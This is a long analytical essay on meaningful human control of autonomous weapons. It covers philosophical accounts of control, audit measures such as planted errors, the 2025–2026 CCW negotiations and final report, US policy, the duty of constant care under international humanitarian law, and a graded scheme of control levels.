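Suppose the army keeps the ordinary Harpy but has an officer approve each dive from a screen that shows only the radar signal. He couldn't see whether a family was sheltering near the radar, so he would approve the attack either way. A human now makes the last decision before every strike, but the strikes don't respond to human reasons any better than before.

Not everyone would call the first case control. Devitt describes an arrow with stabilisers that return it to its programmed path, and says that no human controls it, though it acts in accordance with human intent. In everyday use, having control of something usually includes being able to stop it, and the commander of the camera-equipped Harpy might be asleep when it turns away.

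This dispute is partly about words, but the two kinds of control also protect people in different ways. A weapon that responds well to the reasons its designers anticipated can protect civilians in situations the designers thought of, while a person who can see what is happening and stop the attack may also help in situations nobody thought of. A rule that required only one kind of control would leave out a useful protection.

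### Whose reasons?

The tracking condition requires a weapon to respond to human reasons, but it does not specify whose. They could be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator. Suppose a commander orders an attack on a hospital, and the weapon does not fire because the hospital is on a no-strike list in its software. The weapon has tracked the reasons of the people who made the law and the list, but not the commander's. Most people would be glad of that, but it is odd to say that the commander has meaningful control over a weapon that did not carry out his order.

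*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes a scale that helps sort such cases. Intentions are the reasons closest to what the machine does, followed by plans, norms and values. With a Harpy, the intention might be to destroy a radar this afternoon and the plan to open a route for aircraft. The norms include proportionality, and one of the values is the protection of civilian life. The Harpy tracks the intention fairly well and the norms badly. The scale doesn't specify which reasons should take priority when they conflict, but for weapons the law should override any commander's intention.

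Philosophers also dispute what counts as a reason. Suppose a commander who wants a quick victory launches an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot comply with the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons and he understands what it will do. They accept that meaningful control is not enough to make an attack right.

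*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must instead track normative reasons, which are considerations that really count for or against an action, not just whatever motivates the person in charge. On this view, the criminal commander's weapon is not under meaningful control, though he is still to blame. The change makes the standard more useful for protecting civilians, but it weakens the link between control and responsibility. If a strike would kill a child, that counts against it whoever gives the order. A weapon that responds to this fact is not responding to any particular person's reasons, so we can't tell from its behaviour who is responsible.

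Tracing can identify the person responsible, while tracking assesses how the weapon behaves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and treats the main task as building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, rather than finding someone to blame. But relatives of people killed by an autonomous weapon may also want to know who is to blame.

### Measuring responsiveness

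Tracking depends on what a system would do if the facts were different, so engineers can test it with pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact. In a hypothetical test, 100 scenarios each contain a military radar that the commander would want to attack, and another 100 are identical except that a family is beside the antenna. The ordinary Harpy attacks in 95 scenarios of each kind, so the family makes no difference. With an officer who sees only the radar signal, it attacks in 93 of each. The version with a camera attacks in 90 scenarios without a family and 20 with one.

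This test measures responsiveness, which an operator's causal share does not measure. The coin-tossing operator has a causal share of 100% but would show no responsiveness, attacking about 50 times in each set.

The difference alone is not enough. A weapon that attacked in 70 scenarios without a family and none with one would also score 70, but it would be much safer for civilians than the one that attacks 20 families. A weapon could also pass this test and still fire on a crew that was surrendering. Somebody has to decide which facts to test, and the list of facts that might matter in a war has no obvious end.

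Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest measuring human control by asking whether people feel in control, whether they have the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later judge the team's decisions ethical. They had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. The soldiers felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of sight, but some did not want the extra work of approving many of its actions.

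People may feel in control of a machine that would have done the same thing without them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, therefore combines questionnaires with measures of what drivers do. A study of targeting officers would also need both kinds of evidence.

### One expert far away

The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who may be far from the attack. Suppose an engineer understands the Harpy's seeker perfectly and accepts that people may blame her for what it does. Read literally, the condition would then hold for every Harpy her company sells, including one that a foreign army launches over a town ten years later.

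Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven probably don't intend this. They say tracing needs people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps to prevent unwanted outcomes". The engineer could improve the seeker, but she could not cancel that launch or reduce the search area. The person who understands a weapon should also know where it is going and have the authority to stop the launch.

That person will still depend on others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the user of such a system to an airline pilot, who relies on engineers and inspectors but should check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. Designers must make that check possible. A manufacturer that hid the seeker's failure rate from the officer would make it very hard for him to do his duty.

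### When the machine shapes the judgement

So far, meaningful control has depended only on how well the machine responds to human reasons. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, objects that the machine also influences the human. She rejects the assumption that technology is a neutral tool that people direct as they like. The sensors, software and screens of an AI-enabled weapon system affect what its operators notice, how they interpret it and how quickly they act.

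Schwarz also uses Fischer and Ravizza's theory. To be a moral agent, the operator must know enough to foresee the likely results and must own the process by which she decides, without undue influence. Schwarz doubts that operators of AI-enabled weapons can meet these conditions.

Besides automation bias, she points to a tendency to treat a complicated machine as an expert with intentions of its own. Experience might correct this, but frequent software updates can leave an operator with an outdated idea of how the system behaves.

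The operator's knowledge is also limited. AI systems work only with what people can turn into data, and it is much easier to label a chair or a cat than friendship or enmity. Schwarz compares a machine's recommendation with an order from a commander who is prejudiced against people with dark skin. An operator who knows the commander may recognise the prejudice and challenge the order, but she may be unable to see a similar bias in the software.

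Speed makes meaningful human control harder. The US Army's ATLAS project aimed to let ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of the study of control systems, warned in 1960 that with a very fast machine "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". Schwarz adds that a system which keeps suggesting actions creates a sense of urgency, and that people who rely on it may gradually lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

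Operators may learn to accept a weapon's targeting criteria as their own, which is a serious problem for the tracking condition, the requirement that a weapon respond to human reasons. An officer who has approved thousands of Lavender's recommendations may sincerely come to think that the people it marks are the right ones to attack. A test that compared his judgement with the system's would then find close agreement, but it would not show whether the system was responding to his reasons or he had adopted its criteria.

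One reply is to make the important decisions earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish "prior control", which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from "realtime control", which they exercise as it arises. Prior control addresses Schwarz's point about speed better than her point about knowledge, because planners use software and databases too, as those of the Minab strike reportedly did.

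Others accept Schwarz's evidence but think it justifies a stricter standard of control, not giving up on control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* cites the limits she describes to argue that requiring only that an operator be "in the kill chain" is too loose. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that did not involve weapons, gives some support to both sides, because it shows that a system's design shapes judgement, and designers can change that design. The number of actions a system offered affected how accurately people chose, how long they took and how responsible participants thought the overseer was.

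Schwarz's argument may also apply too widely. Maps, drill and superior officers have always shaped soldiers' judgement, yet nobody concludes that soldiers never control their rifles. Schwarz could reply that a soldier can question an officer or check a map, whereas even a neural network's programmers may not understand it. That is a good reply for the systems she has in mind, but it has little relevance to a Harpy, because an officer can learn the priorities stored in it.

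Schwarz says only that she is "doubtful", and she accepts that meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept. Her objection shows that control over AI-enabled weapons would be slow and expensive to achieve, not that it is impossible. But armies buy these systems largely for their speed, so in practice such control may often not be achieved.

### Signs of real control

An army, or an inspector with access to its records, could look for several signs that control is real. The easiest to measure is the time spent checking each target. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, one officer can check 32 targets in an eight-hour shift. If the log records 300 approvals in that shift, he can't have checked most of them properly. Long review times are much weaker evidence that he did, since they may include time spent waiting for the screen to load.

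An inspector should also find out what the officer looked at and whether any of it came from a source the machine had not already used.

A rejection rate can be judged only against the machine's error rate. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and officers reject 5, at least 95 wrong ones are approved. If only 2 are wrong, 5 rejections may be too many. In *Don't blame me*, participants rejected every action offered in 6 to 22 of 700 decisions, depending on how many actions they saw. Those numbers alone don't show whether participants rejected too few. Setting officers a quota would also be a mistake, because they could meet it by rejecting targets at random.

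Planted errors are a better test. The army adds strike proposals it knows are wrong, makes sure none can lead to a strike, and counts how many the officers stop. The errors must resemble real ones, so the test should include a school that an old database lists as a barracks, not just a blurred photograph of a bus. The test also needs many errors, because an officer who misses 14% of them still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 in a short test. To show with about 95% confidence that an officer misses fewer than 1%, the army would need him to catch all of about 300 planted errors.

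Catching an error is useless if the officer cannot act on it. An inspector could ask whether one refusal stops a strike or a superior can pass the target to someone else. The inspector should also ask what happened to the last few people who refused. If nobody can remember a refusal, either the machine almost never makes errors or people have learned not to object.

When nobody approves individual strikes, as with the Harpy, the same checks apply to the launch. An inspector could see how long the planners spent on the search area, whether they had recent information about civilians there, and how often they cancelled or shortened a mission. The planted error might be a search area that contains a civilian airport.

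All of this depends on records of what people saw, how long they took, what they decided and what the weapon hit. A log can show that an officer opened a file, but not that he read it. But a log of the time spent on each Lavender recommendation and the sources consulted would still settle much of the dispute between the IDF and the officers who described 20-second checks.

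## What have states agreed about human control?

In September 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW agreed by consensus that armed forces need "control and human judgment" to use autonomous weapons lawfully. They did not agree on how much control a person must have, or when, and their text is not binding. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body in which states discuss these weapons, had worked on the text for 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Much of the argument was about the word "control", which the United States had long refused to accept.

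### The American standard

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It also requires realistic testing and a legal review.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately open. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, explains that the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, and can differ between functions of the same weapon. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition over a city.

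This makes the standard easy to apply to very different weapons, but hard to fail. An operator who approves strikes by reflex would fail it, as the American delegation has accepted. But a crew that launches a Harpy exercises judgement when it chooses the search area and the type of radar to target, whether it sends the weapon over an empty desert or a town. In either case, the crew can't tell from the phrase "appropriate levels" whether that judgement was enough.

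Mako and Al-Thani read the directive as requiring that people be able to intervene in a weapon's functions and override them when necessary. This reading is probably too generous, because the directive's definition also covers weapons that nobody can override, and the directive regulates these weapons without banning them. In their main example, a naval operator in the Red Sea must decide before a munition attacks a suspected enemy vessel. Because a person makes the final decision, the example has little bearing on a weapon that selects targets by itself.

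The United States objects to the word "control", arguing that no single threshold could suit every weapon and mission, and that IHL already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. It fears that a fixed standard would handicap its forces against enemies who face no such limits. It also argues that too much attention to technical control over a machine can obscure the responsibility of the people who use it.

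The need for flexibility is a good reason to reject a fixed threshold but not the word "control", since the amount of control can vary with the situation just as the amount of judgement can. The worry about responsibility is better founded, because someone who fires a weapon whenever a light comes on controls every shot without understanding any of them. But a person can also have judgement without control. A commander may think carefully before launching a munition and then be unable to limit what it does for the next nine hours.

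In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The proposed phrase describes how a person should think and behave but sets no requirements for the weapon.

The United States does not seem to have changed the directive in 2025 or early 2026, and in May 2026 the Lieber Institute analysis still treated the 2023 version as the foundation of American policy. In a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted extra contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". But that dispute was about whether a supplier could add its own limits, and the Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy on human control. The American position at the CCW changed more, because six months after refusing "human control" the United States joined a consensus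 on a text that contains the word "control".

### The draft of December 2025

The GGE worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), records provisional agreement, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

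It describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if people set its target parameters in advance, so the Harpy is included. A weapon also counts if an army uses it only to damage objects or cause injury, which makes the word "lethal" rather misleading. States kept the option of excluding certain types of system later.

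The draft bans the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also bans the use of any autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires in the circumstances. Under that second rule, the same munition could be lawful over a desert but unlawful over a town.

The draft's central sentence on the human role is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. This makes control a means of complying with the law, not an end in itself. A state that believes one careful decision at launch will keep an attack lawful can claim that this decision was the appropriate control in the context. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch himself raised this possibility in 2025, when he asked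 delegations whether the phrase allowed for more indirect control, for instance before the weapon selects a target.

Five measures give the sentence some content. States should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people give due regard to ethics;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
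- ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission;
- make sure that the weapon can be switched off in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

A Harpy that searches a small patch of desert for half an hour and then destroys itself would probably meet all five, but one that circles a town with a civilian airport for nine hours would not, because the commander could not limit its effects to military radars. Nobody approves the individual strike in either case, so the measures are much closer to limits on place and time than to a rule that a person must consider each target.

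Read literally, "military objects" excludes soldiers, so the phrase would discourage states from using autonomous weapons against people at all. The delegates probably meant "military objectives", the usual, broader legal term. Nine months later the ICRC was still asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, so it evidently did not think one already existed.

The draft also asks states to test the weapons realistically, train their users, investigate possible violations and prevent automation bias "as much as possible", but it doesn't explain how. An army could add an hour to a training course and claim to have done something about automation bias, while still giving its officers 20 seconds to check each target.

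### What changed in the final report

The GGE adopted its final report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The comparison here relies on automatic transcripts of the meetings and on Human Rights Watch's account of the cuts, not on the official text. The UN does not treat the transcripts as official records, and Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so the exact wording of the adopted paragraphs is uncertain.

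The definition became more precise. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, in den Bosch said before the adoption that he understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. The Harop can search by itself, so it would seem to count even if its crews normally steer it.

He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which does not appear in the December draft. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as one particular formation. If they choose only a class of target and the weapon finds the members, the weapon is still autonomous. This is very close to the distinction in the American directive between one formation of tanks and any tank of a given model.

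Delegates' descriptions of the result suggest that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". The word order seems to have been deliberate. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to apply "human" to both nouns. In the new phrase it applies only to "judgment", which may have let the United States accept "control" without accepting "human control". Italy described control and judgement as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", which would include a commander who sets limits before launch and then has no contact with the weapon. France, however, understood the report as affirming that humans exercise control over these systems.

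Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also lost its references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of the weapons. It adds that the report now covers only IHL, not all international law. Brazil and in den Bosch described the scope a little more broadly, as the international law that applies in armed conflict.

The December draft included a paragraph under which states would refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that in den Bosch publicly explained on 3 September why he had removed the paragraph that Austria identified as the one on manufacturing. He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He was probably right about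 both words.

Delegates listed further losses a week later, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records Brazil's objection that the report no longer properly recognises the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Norway regrets the loss of a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. Turkey was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the evening of 4 September, so this requirement was apparently removed within hours. Ireland regrets that states no longer have to review a weapon's legality again after modifying it.

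Brazil, Ireland and others also objected that the report does not mention predictability, reliability or traceability. Brazil said all previous versions had contained these words, but the December draft does not. Ireland did find all three ideas in the chair's draft of 5 June, and Armenia welcomed safeguards on reliability as late as 3 September. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The United States said some of the missing matters, including reviews after modification, needed more time.

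### Which parts address error and which address responsibility

Most of the disputed provisions were meant either to prevent wrongful attacks or to ensure that someone is held accountable for them, and a few could do both.

| Provision in the drafts of 2025 and 2026 | Mainly addresses | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Error | Weakened or cut |
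| Predictability and reliability | Error | Cut |
| Legal review after modification | Error | Cut |
| Measures against bias | Error | Kept in some form |
| Human authorisation of changes to the mission | Both | Cut |
| Human judgement and control | Both | Kept, but reworded |
| Traceability | Responsibility | Cut |
| Accountability stays with people, not machines | Responsibility | Kept |

Human authorisation of changes belongs under both headings because a munition that changes its own list of targets may attack the wrong thing, and no person will have decided that it should. Bias is harder to place because the December draft treated bias in data and automation bias separately, and Norway, which welcomed the report's emphasis on reducing bias, did not say which it meant. Better data would reduce the machine's errors, whereas less automation bias would also make an officer's approval more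 meaningful.

The cuts removed more of the protection against error than of the language about responsibility. But the remaining language on responsibility is mainly a principle. It rules out blaming the machine but doesn't identify the person to blame. If a munition leaves its search area and hits a clinic, a victim's family can learn from the report that some human or state remains accountable for decisions about the weapon. Traceability, which was cut, would presumably have helped them find out which decision led to the attack.

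### The states that want new rules and those that don't

Austria wants a treaty because it fears that each state will otherwise interpret the law in its own way. It told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control, that the report fell well short of its hopes, and that a few delegations had introduced some of the changes at the last minute. It still wanted to negotiate on the basis of the report.

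The ICRC also argued that the GGE had finished its job and that its old mandate was over. It criticised the report for mostly recalling general rules without turning them into guidance for the people who build and use these weapons. The ICRC wants a protocol that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

Russia sees no convincing reason for new bans or restrictions. It told the meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and "can significantly reduce the negative impact" of their use under IHL, apparently meaning that they could do less harm. This is the argument from human error, which the United States made more fully, with examples, in its 2018 working paper. Russia gave no examples or figures, and without published error rates other states cannot check its claim.

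Russia called human control an important element in complying with international humanitarian law, and did not conclude that people should leave the decision to machines. But it said each state should choose the form that control takes. Russia therefore accepts the term that the United States rejects, but would let each state decide what it means. The American directive is also vague, but outsiders can read it and hold the department to it.

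Turkey joined the consensus only after recording a long list of reservations, which appear in the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Turkey holds that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It reads each "must" in the report as referring only to obligations that a state already has, so on this interpretation it has agreed to very little that is new. It also opposes using the GGE's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

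Singapore also hopes for binding rules, but has warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states that build and use these weapons stayed out. This objection is serious because a strict ban that binds only states without autonomous weapons would protect few civilians directly. Supporters can answer that a treaty may put pressure on states that have not joined, and that the September text shows what is lost by waiting for every state.

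### Does the law already require human control?

If international humanitarian law (IHL) already requires human control, a state cannot avoid the requirement by refusing to sign a treaty. The United States accepts that existing law requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, but says it does not require any fixed level of control over the weapon.

The legal scholar Shin-Shin Hua bases a requirement of human control on the duty of constant care. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. "Constant" suggests that the duty lasts as long as the operation does, so a single check before launch would not satisfy it. Only people and states can owe the duty, because IHL does not impose obligations on machines. If a munition searches for nine hours, somebody must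 be able to take care throughout, and a person who can neither learn what is happening nor affect the weapon can't do that.

One reply is that the law requires care, not control. Gunners cannot call back a shell, yet nobody thinks every artillery shot breaks the duty of constant care. They take care beforehand, when they choose the target and the ammunition. But a shell lands within a minute or two, and the situation rarely changes much in that time. The comparison with artillery therefore works for an autonomous weapon that searches an empty area for a short time, and it gets weaker as the search gets longer.

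The argument from human error complicates the duty of constant care, which exists to spare civilians rather than to keep people involved. If a weapon hit fewer civilians without a supervisor than with one, the duty would seem to favour leaving the supervisor out. Staff would still have to check that the weapon continued to perform well, but they could do this by studying the results each evening instead of watching every attack.

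Neither Turkey nor the United States is a party to the 1977 protocol, so the protocol itself does not bind them to the duty of constant care. Many lawyers regard the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. But Turkey put on record that joining the consensus in September did not mean it accepted the text's formulations as settled custom.

The duty of constant care therefore supports some of the measures in the December draft well, especially short searches, small areas and a way to switch the weapon off. Under this duty, sending a munition out for hours without a radio link is hard to defend when a suitable munition with one is available. The duty gives much less support to a rule that a person must approve each target, because an army can often take care in other ways. The American phrase "good faith human judgement and care" is closer to this duty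 than it first appears, but it leaves out the word "constant".

### Two more years

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. According to Anews, it gave the GGE two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

This goes further than the old mandate, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). But it falls short of the mandate to negotiate a binding treaty that Austria, the ICRC and many others had requested. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots warned that postponing binding rules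 "puts civilians and humanity at risk" (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

Counts of the states in favour of new rules vary because the states have endorsed different things. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 that supported binding rules specifically (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC cited 163 states that had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, though not necessarily a binding one.

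None of these majorities is enough in the CCW, where a single party can block a decision. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Each CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so both countries could let a new one pass without joining it, but they have little reason to do so.

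Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. South Africa wants negotiations but also warned against moving them, because separate talks could deepen the divisions between states. If the work stays in the CCW, delegations have until the end of 2028 to again propose predictability, traceability and human authorisation of changes, but the states that had them removed in September can block them again.

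## Can one standard reduce error and keep humans responsible?

A standard of human control that aims both to reduce wrongful attacks and to keep someone responsible for them has to be tested on each aim separately, because it could achieve one without the other. If a general signed for every weapon in the army, victims' relatives would know whom to hold responsible, but no attack would become more accurate. A very accurate weapon that none of the army's officers understood would reduce errors, but nobody could fairly be held responsible for those that remained.

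Under the harm test, a standard must not lead to more expected wrongful harm than the best available alternative. Expected harm weights each outcome by its probability, so a 1 in 50 chance of killing ten civilians counts as 0.2 deaths. The alternative must serve the same lawful aim, because otherwise never firing would always score best. It might be another weapon, a person assisted by a machine, or waiting until the street is empty. If the aim is to protect people, the count must also include those the weapon fails to protect.

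The responsibility test requires at least one person to have enough knowledge and power to answer for the attack. She must know what the weapon might mistake for a target and what is likely to be near it. She must also be able to limit the attack, call it off or refuse to launch it. Unlike the tracing condition, this test requires power over the attack as much as understanding.

### When the tests agree

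Some measures both reduce error and help keep humans responsible. If an officer gets a second source of information about each target, he can catch more errors and has less excuse for those he misses. If a commander shortens a munition's search, fewer civilians will wander into the area, and her knowledge of it will still be fairly current when the munition strikes.

The tests give different results when a person is slower than the machine or worse at recognising targets. An operator with a veto may then block several lawful strikes for each wrongful one, and in missile defence people can die as a result. The tests also give different results when engineers reduce a weapon's mistakes in ways that make it harder to understand, because commanders then know less about what the remaining mistakes will be.

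Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, considers technical safeguards that take some power away from the operator, such as a digital map that prevents a weapon from attacking hospitals. He worries that a strong preference for human control could count against such safeguards. He observes that most cars lacked speed limiters and alcohol locks, though either could make roads much safer, because people tend to put the driver's freedom first.

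But a lock need not weaken responsibility, because a person and a machine can each have a veto. Suppose an operator orders 100 attacks, 10 of them wrongful, and the lock stops 7 of the wrongful ones and 3 of the lawful ones. Only 3 wrongful attacks go ahead, and a person chose each of them. The danger, as Smith also points out, is that people may order attacks more freely if they expect the machine to catch their mistakes. If the operator became careless and ordered 40 wrongful attacks, the same lock would let 12 through, more than the 10 he would have made without it.

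### Three jobs for a person

Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, complained in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) that the demand for meaningful human control was "little more than an empty box". They tried to give the demand content by working out what the human controller is there to do.

One job of the human operator is to act as a fail-safe, keeping a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm around a lawful target. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than people overall may therefore make some that a person would easily catch. This supports a human check only if the person prevents more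 harm than he causes by wrongly stopping the machine. The difference in mistakes also supports Smith's lock, since a machine may catch mistakes that a person would miss.

The person must also be an "accountability attractor", someone a court could hold criminally responsible if the attack were a war crime. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks a conscientious commander can avoid a responsibility gap by using the weapon only where she can tell that its attacks will be permissible. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich adds that she need not be certain of the result. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if she could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without that order.

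Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander must then be confident that the real battlefield is similar to the one she has in mind. After she launches a Harpy, the enemy may move a radar from an empty field to a spot beside a school. She could then say that she had no way of knowing, and a court might agree. They don't think compensation from the state can fill this gap, because it repairs damage, whereas a criminal trial punishes a person and declares the act wrong.

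Finally, the person must be a moral agent who makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Burri sees nothing disrespectful in a machine attacking an enemy soldier, just as he sees nothing inconsiderate in a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this view reduces killing to a check on whether the target is lawful and leaves out the value of the target's life. Neither the harm test nor the responsibility test covers this concern. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object to a weapon that chose which people to kill, even if it made hardly any errors and its commander understood it perfectly.

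### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think one level of control can suit every weapon. The Dutch government proposed that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this too permissive, because a weapon could then search for targets among civilians with nobody supervising it. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, because it would forbid Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets and has caused little controversy over its autonomy.

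Their default is Level 1 or Level 2 on Sharkey's scale, so a person must choose each target, either unaided or from a list. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Each exception would be one of their "if-then" rules, and its "if" part would cover:

- what the mission is, including whether it is attack or defence, whether people chose the target in advance, and whether anyone is inside it;
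- where the weapon will operate, including whether civilians, friendly forces or enemy machines are present;
- how the weapon works, including whether it loiters, learns or belongs to a swarm, since each of these makes its behaviour harder to predict.

In one of their examples, if a weapon defends only against objects and its surroundings are orderly enough, a person must supervise it and be able to override its choices. They also suggest how far states should loosen the default.

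| Situation | Lowest level they suggest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People chose the target in advance | Level 3, approval | The operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed |
| The targets are people, or occupied vehicles or buildings, in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present | Level 3, approval | Somebody must check whether the enemy is wounded or surrendering |
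| The weapon only defends against objects such as shells and missiles | Level 4, veto | The weapon does not target people, and an attack may leave very little time |
| The weapon loiters, learns or swarms | Usually Level 1 or 2 | Its behaviour is harder to predict |

Amoroso and Tamburrini made their rule for defensive weapons stricter between 2019 and 2021. Their 2019 report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, would have allowed a veto for any weapon with "exclusively defensive functions", which could have included a gun that guards a base against people. Their 2021 version limits the exception to defence against objects.

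They do not count Level 5, at which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after launch, as meaningful control unless the time and space are so limited that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to the operator. They count a salvo of missiles at one particular line of tanks as Level 1, and it meets this condition even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. A British Brimstone missile that searches for targets inside a box its operator drew does not meet it, because the operator has not identified what the missile will hit. The Royal Air Force once had a version that could only work this way. Using it would have broken the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force asked for a modification that let a person select the target by laser.

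Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, doubts that there is a significant moral difference between choosing a particular person to attack and giving a weapon a description of whom to attack. An operator might choose one man because he wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a base, or she might tell a weapon to attack anyone within a set area who meets the same description. If the information is equally good, Davidovic thinks all that matters is which method works better.

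Her objection has some force against excluding the Brimstone, which cannot loiter, so its operator must already have good reason to think there are targets in the box. It has much less force against a weapon that searches for nine hours, because the description stays the same while the information about who is in the box gets worse.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also want operators to understand what the machine has observed and why it recommends a target. In the 2019 report, they say that a weapon that does not make these things clear is incompatible with meaningful control, and they admit that most deep neural networks do not. This requirement could rule out many AI-based weapons, even if a person approved every shot. It might not make the remaining weapons much safer, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from explanations across the experiments they combined.

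The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and allow the rest within limits. The main difference is that Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme would keep any new kind of weapon under strict control until states agreed to an exception for it, even if negotiations took years.

### Four cases

The graded scheme has three simpler alternatives: requiring a person to approve every attack, setting limits in advance within which the weapon works alone, and certifying the weapon before use with no human supervision afterwards.

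The table applies all four standards to the same cases. Published data on error rates are too poor to settle the harm test, so its results are judgements about where the greater risk lies.

| Case | Approval of each attack | Preset limits | Certification alone | Graded scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship defends itself against incoming missiles | Fails on harm, because the crew cannot approve shots fast enough in a large attack | Passes both if the captain adapts the limits to the traffic around the ship | Doubtful on both, because tests do not show which aircraft are nearby today | Passes both, though more because the captain decides when to switch the system on than because of the veto |
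| A munition hunts radars in an empty area | Passes both if the radio link works, but an operator who sees only a radar signal adds little | Passes both if the search is short and the area stays empty | Doubtful on both, because someone still has to check that the area is empty | Passes on responsibility, but may fail on harm if the army uses a cruder weapon instead |
| A drone completes an attack on a human-chosen target after jamming | Passes both if the approval covers one target and impact is seconds away | Passes both if the drone must give up when it loses the target or runs out of time | Passes on responsibility, because a person chose the target, but is doubtful on harm, because the drone may follow a truck into a crowd | Passes both if the drone stays locked on to the chosen target and impact is close |
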